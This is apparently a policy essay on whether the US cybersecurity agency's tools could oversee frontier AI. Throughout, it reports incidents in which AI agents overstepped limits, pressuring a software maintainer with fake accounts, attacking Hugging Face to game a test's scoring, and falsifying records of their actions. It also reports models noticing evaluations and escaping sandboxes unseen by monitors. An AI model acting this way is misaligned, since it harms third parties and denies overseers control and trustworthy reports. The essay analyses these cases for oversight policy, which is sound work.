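In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a standard hacking exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

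One could blame the people who set up the exercise, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. Anthropic's four incidents happened because somebody had misconfigured the system and connected it to the real internet, while the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Ordinary security precautions would have prevented all of these incidents. AISI's own remedies, described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), were tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and better-designed tests.

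This is a good argument about prevention, but an open connection explains only how Mythos 5 reached real people. To find out why it attacked them, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded that its targets were part of the test, and gave reasons that didn't support the conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

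The closest precedent in cybersecurity for an AI system that causes harm by itself is the employee who misuses legitimate access. Companies limit what each employee can reach and keep records of what they do, and the same measures work on AI agents. But a developer may run thousands of copies of a model with the same fault, whereas a dishonest employee is one person. AI overseers also have a harder job because they have to consider what a system might do by itself as well as who might attack or misuse it.

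### Repairing a model after release

A software maker that discovers a flaw can publish an update. An AI developer can do the same if its model runs only on computers the developer controls. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did in January 2025, nobody can withdraw them.

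Software makers can't make every customer install an update, as the slow repair of catalogued flaws showed, and AI developers can't make everyone who has downloaded a model replace it. But the owner of a vulnerable server has a reason to install the update, because they could be the victim of an attack. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to write malicious software has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses.

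A closed model is easier to repair than ordinary software in one respect, because its developer can change it for every customer at once. The developer can also withdraw it, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. But a repair is less certain to work. An engineer can often find and correct the faulty lines in a program, while a model's developer has to retrain the model or add filters, then test whether the behaviour has gone. Overseers can correct some of their mistakes about a closed model after release, but they have to find an open model's dangers before release.

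### Young tests, and models that notice them

A company securing its network can choose from long lists of established protections. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) cited a NIST catalogue of about 1,000 of them, in 20 families, and found no equivalent for AI at the time. Evaluators have built many AI tests since then, but AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) described many techniques for monitoring AI as new, with limits that researchers do not understand well.

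An AI model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, whereas a server with an old flaw has that flaw whether or not CISA is scanning it. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

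A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour as a result. Anthropic measured something closer to a change in behaviour by examining the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of its automated audits of the model, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

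A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. But a model can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may harm people it believes are imaginary when it would not harm real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence in either case. Their results support this, because Mythos 5 often attacked even when it could say that real people would suffer.

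Evaluators can also monitor a model as it works, typically by having a second AI system review its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Monitoring gets harder as models need to write down less of their reasoning. When AISI tested models on maths problems without letting them write out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

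In another of AISI's experiments, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. A monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64 per cent of runs overall. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs in the weakest one. 凤凰网 reports that AISI was testing a version without the usual safeguards, and that the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex steps.

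Monitoring is therefore still useful, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Cybersecurity's measurements are less solid than its long catalogues suggest, since nobody knows how much damage multi-factor authentication prevents. AI evaluators have an advantage over network auditors because they can run the same model through the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail, whereas nobody can rerun a real attack on a hospital. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety work. AI tests may eventually become better than cyber audits, but for now, passing a test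 gives overseers limited reassurance about a model.

### Learning from disasters that rarely happen

CISA's proposed rule should bring in thousands of cyber incident reports a year, enough for analysts to see which defences keep failing. Most victims also recover and can explain what happened. The catastrophes that California's AI law addresses should be far rarer.

Suppose a new rule halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without one would be 0.98^10, or 82 per cent, without the rule and 0.99^10, or 90 per cent, with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rule worked. If a rule halved the number of ordinary cyberattacks, a reliable count would show the change within a year.

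Cybersecurity has rare catastrophes too, such as a long national blackout, and officials have no better record of those to learn from. Near misses can partly fill the gap in both fields. Ee and colleagues describe one from 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. The accident defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single switch prevented the explosion. AISI's hacking exercise was also a near miss, and it led AISI to change how it tests models. If a law covered only serious harm, companies would not have to report events like these.

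Near misses show how accidents can begin, but they are a poor guide to how often they would run to completion. The bomb's four safeguards were much less than four times as safe as one, because the same break-up disabled two of them. An AI developer that relies on several monitors has a similar problem if a model can evade all of them with the same method. AI overseers have less experience to learn from and must rely more on tests, which are hard to trust.

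### How fast the models change

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

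If the two figures measured the same thing, the time horizon would have grown 27-fold in 20 months, doubling about every 4.2 months. METR estimates that the trend has a doubling time of about 3.6 months. CISA was working on the final version of its incident-reporting rule throughout those 20 months.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, however, because METR changed the tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so they could not have reliably measured a horizon of 27 hours. The 27-hour figure also applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check, which suit AI models particularly well. The models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none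 of the results useful.

Equal increases in human working time also do not always add equal difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. A model can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

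The human times are also uncertain, since few people attempted some tasks and nobody completed others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis. But comparing two figures from different sets of tasks is less reliable, because the error may affect only one of them. The table shows the result if the March 2025 figure is right and the later one is off by a factor of 2.3.

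| Time horizon in November 2026 | Doublings since March 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.6 | 5.6 months |
| 27 hours | 4.8 | 4.2 months |
| 62 hours | 6.0 | 3.4 months |

Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's data supported and 41 times what Google's supported. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. This is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace a worker for three days.

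CIRCIA allows 18 months between a proposed rule and a final one. Even at the slowest doubling time in the table, the time horizon of AI models (the length of tasks they can complete) would grow about ninefold in that period. A rule that names particular abilities or tests could be out of date before it takes effect. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours would stay useful much longer, since it doesn't depend on what the models can do.

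### Relying on the companies under supervision

In cybersecurity, the government depends on private companies to find some intrusions. FireEye, for example, discovered the SolarWinds intrusion. With frontier AI, officials depend on one small group of companies for access to the models, much of the expertise needed to judge them, and some of the best tools against AI-assisted attacks.

Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model widely. Instead, it gave access to a few infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. Just Security objects that no regulator could have required this, and that the government was relying on a company with which it was openly at odds. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models cut off defenders along with everyone else. Officials may hesitate to issue such an order again if banks and power companies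 come to rely on the models for protection.

Independent evaluators also have to accept conditions on what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check how METR weighed it, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

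A government can reduce this dependence by hiring its own experts. AISI, for example, detected the Mythos 5 incident itself and published a critical account of the model's behaviour. But AISI still needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models or to have models' safeguards turned off. This dependence makes strict oversight harder, especially in the United States, where the federal testing center has much less money than its British counterpart.

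### Where the two risks meet

Some AI risks are also cyber risks. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer version of Mythos on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. No model had completed the second range before.

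A hospital attacked by an AI model needs the same protections as one attacked by a person, such as current software, working backups and early warnings. CISA's ordinary work is therefore useful against this part of AI risk. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but this helps only if someone repairs the flaws before criminals have a comparable model.

Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In Bitsight's 2024 study, organisations took a median of nearly six months to fix catalogued flaws. On those figures, many organisations would still have a flaw when anyone could download an open model able to exploit it. Verizon more recently found a much shorter median, but the organisations it studied had left most catalogued flaws at least partly unfixed.

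The theft of a model's weights would also begin as an ordinary cyberattack, perhaps through a stolen password or a bribed employee. The developer would be the victim, but the thief could then remove the model's safeguards and use it against other people. The developer could not update or withdraw the stolen copy. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos. Such access is less serious than theft if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut the users off.

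An AI developer whose model weights are stolen loses part of its commercial lead, while everyone else bears the risk of misuse. The developer may therefore spend too little on protecting the weights, for the same reason that connected firms underinvest in security. Established protections would help, such as limiting access to the weights and recording every attempt to copy them. They would have to cover the company's internal AI agents as well as its employees, because an agent that can leave its sandbox unnoticed might also be able to reach the weights.

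## Which parts of CISA would work for frontier AI

Most of CISA's tools would be useful for overseeing frontier AI, but only its orders to federal agencies would work with little change. Reporting duties, demands for records and investigations would have to apply to the developer of a harmful model as well as its victims. CISA's place inside a large department is a weakness that an AI oversight body should avoid. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test of these tools so far, because it harmed an outside company and much of what happened is now public.

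### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that the attacker had taken more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests and had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

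OpenAI then let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

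### Who had to report it

No law in force clearly required anyone to tell an American authority about the hack.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force, but the office said the hack fell below the threshold |
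| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, to the state | 72 hours | Not in force until January 2027 |
| CIRCIA | The victim, to CISA | 72 hours | Awaiting a final rule |
| The EU's AI Act | The developer, to the European AI Office | Without undue delay | In force, but with an unclear scope |

Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The state's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the hack might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met them all.

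METR's findings, published 16 days after Snow spoke, strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive. The agents had studied how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification. The state would still have to judge whether the hack showed a greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar hack in 2027 might not require a report in any of the three states.

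Officials would have learned little under California's law even if it had applied. If OpenAI had discovered the hack on 13 July, the last day METR studied, its report would have been due on 28 July, a week after the company told the public. The report could have contained little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In 2024 the company's leaders opposed a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

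The European reporting duty is broader, but its scope is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* found that OpenAI had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and suggested that doubt about what the law covers may be part of the reason.

### What CISA's powers would have added

If CIRCIA's rule had been in force and covered Hugging Face, the company would have had 72 hours to report the attack. CISA would have passed the report to other federal agencies within a day, and could have warned similar platforms to look for the same attacker. If invited, it could also have sent specialists to search Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face was an ordinary hacking victim, so CISA's usual help would have suited it well.

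CISA could have done much less about OpenAI. It can use its 2021 subpoena power only to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment, and CIRCIA's subpoena power applies to organisations that fail to report attacks on their own systems. OpenAI might have had something to report as a victim, because its agents later compromised some of its own infrastructure. But CISA could not have demanded the agents' messages from the Hugging Face attack or an explanation of why earlier warnings had not led the company to stop its tests. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Members of Congress who later demanded the company's records got little.

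A duty to report near misses could have given officials up to two months to question how OpenAI isolated its agents. But to stop the July attack, officials would also have needed staff who could understand the report and the authority to order better isolation, which CIRCIA doesn't provide.

### Reporting near misses

Mandatory reporting would work for AI if the law covered near misses and unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. The word "unexpected" gives developers some room to avoid reporting, because they can claim to have expected almost anything from an experimental model. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model reached a computer its developer had not authorised it to use. Staff could recognise such an event the same day, and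 nobody would have to decide whether the model had been deceptive.

A broad trigger would bring in more reports, but from only a few companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a short notice during an emergency and a fuller account afterwards, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. They also want an agency to be able to revise the definition of an incident. Leaving the definition to CISA delayed CIRCIA for years, while California's fixed definition missed the first important case. A federal law could avoid both problems by setting a definition that applies immediately and letting an agency amend it.

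The reports must also reach people who can act on them. The public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and even the versions that legislators see may leave out what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's emergency office, Cal OES, will publish a summary of the incidents each year from 2027. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to its website. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict sharing such risk assessments, even though federal agencies would lead the response to a national security threat.

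### Investigators who choose their own questions

METR's work at OpenAI is the closest thing in AI to a Cyber Safety Review Board investigation, but it depended on the company's goodwill. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts and invited the researchers back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out. It also set the dates they could study, excluded its own investigation and planned repairs, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could tell readers when a removal mattered, and said it had noted every important one.

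The researchers knew that their investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledged that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to see the evidence would not need an invitation, and so would not face this pressure.

After-the-fact review would therefore carry over to AI, but in a form closer to the National Transportation Safety Board than to the board Biden created. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log incidents like these and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

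The power to demand information needs a similar change. Officials already know who the leading AI developers are, so CISA's method of tracing an unknown owner would be of little use. Officials need transcripts, test results and evidence of what managers knew. To help them get these, Congress could borrow CIRCIA's procedure of requests, subpoenas and court enforcement.

Someone investigating an AI incident may get a detailed record of what each agent did and wrote in its reasoning, which victims of hacking rarely have. Developers would have to keep copies that the agents can't alter, since some of the Hugging Face agents falsified their records. There may also be too much for people to read. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and described those agents as often unreliable. Collecting all the records in a government database would create a target for hackers, as happened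 with the chemical facilities' security plans, so investigators should examine the most sensitive ones on the developer's premises.

### Advising companies that know more than the adviser

CISA's advice helps a small water utility because CISA knows far more about hacking than the utility does. But a frontier AI developer usually knows more about its own model than any official. The federal AI testing center, the nearest counterpart to CISA's advisers, therefore has to offer something the developer lacks, such as classified knowledge of attackers, comparisons with other companies' models or an independent check on the developer's tests. Mitch and colleagues suggest that developers could also use the government's programmes for testing defences and vetting staff.

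The center needs enough time with each model for this to work. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. The same researcher wants the federal process to set out how a company should act on bad results before sharing the model further. For example, the process could require a developer to answer each serious finding in writing, which would be a small burden and would make the advice harder to ignore.

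The government also has to give the work to the people who know most about AI. In *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (Tews, 2026), Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who criticised the National Cyber Director's weak position, said many people had questioned why the NSA decides which models the June order covers, when the testing center presumably has more AI expertise. The NSA knows more about hacking, so it is well suited to judging models' cyber abilities, but it would be less suited to the role if the process expanded to biological weapons or loss of control.

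### Orders to agencies and conditions on purchases

Binding directives are the easiest part of CISA to extend to AI, because the federal government has clear authority over its own systems. CISA could order agencies to list the AI agents they use, limit what each one can reach and record what it does. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also suggests requiring agents that deal with critical systems to carry an identity, so that defenders can recognise a malicious one and warn others. Agencies may be slow to comply, since most missed the deadline for secure cloud settings and limits on AI agents would similarly disrupt people's daily work.

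The government could influence developers through what it buys. Mitch and colleagues describe extending FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, to AI developers. A developer would write a security plan, an outside assessor would check it, and the government could suspend approval if the developer fell short. This would bind only companies that want federal business, and very strict conditions could deter some of them.

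Purchasing conditions that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. Federal buyers could instead require a supplier to isolate all its models during dangerous tests. They would have more leverage if they could buy from several developers, because an agency that depends on one can't easily threaten to switch suppliers. Purchasing rules would therefore be useful alongside a general safety law but would not adequately replace one.

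### Joint planning and the PHP flaws

A few AI developers can see much of how criminals misuse their models, so planning with them should be easier than planning with thousands of utilities. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that rivals who share safety information directly could break antitrust law, and proposes a third party as go-between. Congress would need to extend the protections of the 2015 information-sharing law to information about dangers other than hacking, such as a discovery that several models can help design a biological weapon.

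Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, tested how well people can coordinate when AI finds a problem. Security researchers found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before the sites were repaired. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

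The flaws were found and fixed without any order from a regulator, which supports the case for leaving such work to industry. Keeping the flaws secret was harder, and the Treasury's GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse has the same problem because anyone it tells about an unfixed flaw could leak it. It would have to limit early warnings to those who can help, such as the software's maintainers and the hosting companies that run many websites.

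CISA's catalogue can't help much before a fix exists, and once one does, CISA can order only federal agencies to install it. Other organisations may need practical help. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that giving a hospital a powerful model won't make the hospital safer if nobody there can fit the model into its systems. Joint planning will therefore work best if it includes the people who make the repairs.

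### Outside advisers and a home in government

A committee of outside experts could help an AI agency notice problems that its staff and the industry overlook. The Department of Homeland Security closed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in March 2025. Because there are only a few leading developers, a new committee could easily become a private meeting between the regulator and the companies it oversees. The committee would need independent researchers and representatives of the people AI might harm, and it should publish its advice on general policy. Discussions of unfixed flaws could stay private, as they do in CISA's councils.

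Being part of a large department has hurt CISA, as the delay to its budget and the closure of its industry council showed. The AI testing center has a further problem because it is part of the Commerce Department. Since Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, a developer that tells the center about a model's dangerous ability may wonder who else in the department will find out.

Even a fully independent commission could change policy when its majority changes, as the Federal Communications Commission did. Wherever Congress puts the AI body, it should set the body's duties in law, give it its own budget line and limit the sharing of its testers' findings with enforcement officials.

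| Part of CISA | Nearest AI counterpart | What it would need | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Federal AI testing center | More time with unreleased models and written answers from developers | Transfers with changes |
| Orders to federal agencies | CISA directives that cover agencies' AI systems | A list of the AI agents each agency uses | Transfers |
| Purchasing rules, as an addition for AI | Proposed federal approval of AI developers | Conditions that cover a supplier's unreleased models | Transfers with changes |
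| Mandatory incident reporting | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Near misses and a definition that officials can update | Transfers with changes |
| Power to demand information | No general federal power | Access to transcripts and internal records, with court enforcement | CIRCIA's procedure transfers with changes; the 2021 subpoena does not |
| Joint planning with companies | GOLD EAGLE | Legal protection for sharing information about non-cyber dangers | Transfers with changes |
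| After-the-fact review | METR's investigation at OpenAI | A permanent body with subpoena power that chooses its cases | Transfers with changes |
| Outside advisory committee | The Homeland Security board that closed in 2025 | Members from outside the industry and published advice | Transfers with changes |
| A home in a large department | The testing center's place in Commerce | Its own legal duties and budget instead | Does not transfer |

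### Proposals to share information sooner

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to recognise AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the sector proposed in the nonprofit's August 2026 report would include models, data centres and chips. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the nonprofit's report, argue that one attack on AI systems could spread to many sectors at once. Maksimov favours CISA because it already leads eight sectors and works across all of them. Designation can also give companies free help after an attack and current threat intelligence.

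This proposal treats weak cybersecurity mainly as a coordination problem, which a formal place in the partnership would help solve. The water sector has had a lead agency since 1998 and still faces few binding cybersecurity rules, which is a reason not to rely on that approach. Designation as critical infrastructure could help protect a developer from thieves, but would do little about a developer whose own agents attack another company. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, perhaps within an existing sector, and predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads.

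*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, an older proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would alert the government to dangerous abilities before they cause an incident. It was written while Biden's AI order was still in force. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities to the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. That office would pass each report to a group led by an agency with the relevant expertise. In the proposal's example, CISA learns that a new model can find flaws in old computer systems and hires the developer to scan infrastructure companies' systems before criminals have a similar tool.

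The office would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. CISA estimated about $5,700 per cyber incident report, but judging a new AI ability takes more specialised work. The proposal assumes that warnings reach defenders too late and that nobody is clearly responsible for acting on them. The cybersecurity record supports both assumptions. The ISACs complained about late warnings as early as 2004.

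The export office has looked like a worse choice since June 2026, because developers would have to report dangerous abilities to the department that recently took two models off the market. The Federation of American Scientists lists CISA and the testing center among the alternatives. Developers would have less to fear from reporting to either one, especially if the law limited how other agencies could use the reports.

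### Proposals to give a regulator more power

Mitch and colleagues drew four options from their study of seven regulated industries. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to set security standards for developers of high-risk models. The institute would inspect companies, test their defences and penalise failures, and could suspend a developer's operations. An industry consortium that certifies its own members would be cheaper for companies but probably more lenient. The case for compulsory standards rests on the assumption that neither market forces nor a weak regulator will produce enough security. The standards would mainly protect models from theft, misuse and tampering, so Congress would need further rules for models that cause harm on their own.

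Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would regulate the models' development as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

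The plan implies that voluntary promises and published safety documents fail because competition penalizes a company that slows down alone. The two connected firms in the earlier example faced the same problem when protection was expensive. Embedded evaluators would also address a weakness in the Hugging Face case, where METR's researchers arrived after the attack. An evaluator already at OpenAI in May might have seen the first signs of trouble. The power to block training is much stronger than any CISA has had. It would need published criteria and a quick appeal, because current tests can wrongly pass or fail a model.

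David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October he had warned that a bill that Anthropic reportedly wrote would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of California's threshold. Ball also warns that any fixed threshold will cover smaller companies as technology improves.

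Sacks is right to be suspicious, since large companies can afford inspections that might ruin a startup. But Congress could protect startups by applying the heaviest duties only to companies with large revenues, as California does. Anthropic's interest in the bill is a reason to examine its details, but it isn't evidence of whether embedded evaluators or outside tests would work.

*Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Sacks had also told Amodei in September to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for permission. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An agreement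 among so few companies is more likely to succeed than one among thousands of utilities, but any of them can still leave when a rival gets ahead.

A regulator would also have to build these tools in the right order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan OpenAI published in June because it "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence". An audit, for example, needs a standard to check against and enough trained auditors. The chemical facility programme's slow start is a good reason to hire inspectors before their first deadline.

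### Proposals that rely on the industry

Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government is too slow to lead. *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (Tews, 2026) takes as its main example Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets partners use its Mythos model to find software flaws. The partners first asked for strict confidentiality. By May 2026 Anthropic had decided this was too risky and let them share their findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public. Tews doubts that a federal agency could have changed course so quickly, and wants officials to follow the industry's lead while setting minimum requirements.

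CISA's incident-reporting rule is good evidence for Tews's view of government. But the industry itself came up with the confidentiality that Anthropic corrected, and Anthropic had its own reasons to correct it. OpenAI had the technical knowledge to act on the warning signs in May, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face in July. An industry can respond quickly to dangers it wants to fix and still neglect those that mainly threaten other people.

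Ball shares the doubts about a central regulator but would give companies a stronger incentive. The government would authorise several private oversight bodies, and a developer could join one. The body would check that the developer met a high standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies could try different methods and compete on cost, and the government would step in if they competed by lowering standards. Ball assumes that a single regulator adapts too slowly and is vulnerable to political pressure, and that companies do too little without a reward.

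This is close to the bargain of legal protection in exchange for better security that Congress gave up in 2015. Ball's proposal would also extend oversight to whole companies, including models they use only internally, so an oversight body could have inspected OpenAI's tests before the attack. But the legal protection would not have applied in the Hugging Face case, because no customer misused a model. A developer worried mainly about its own agents would therefore have little extra reason to join.
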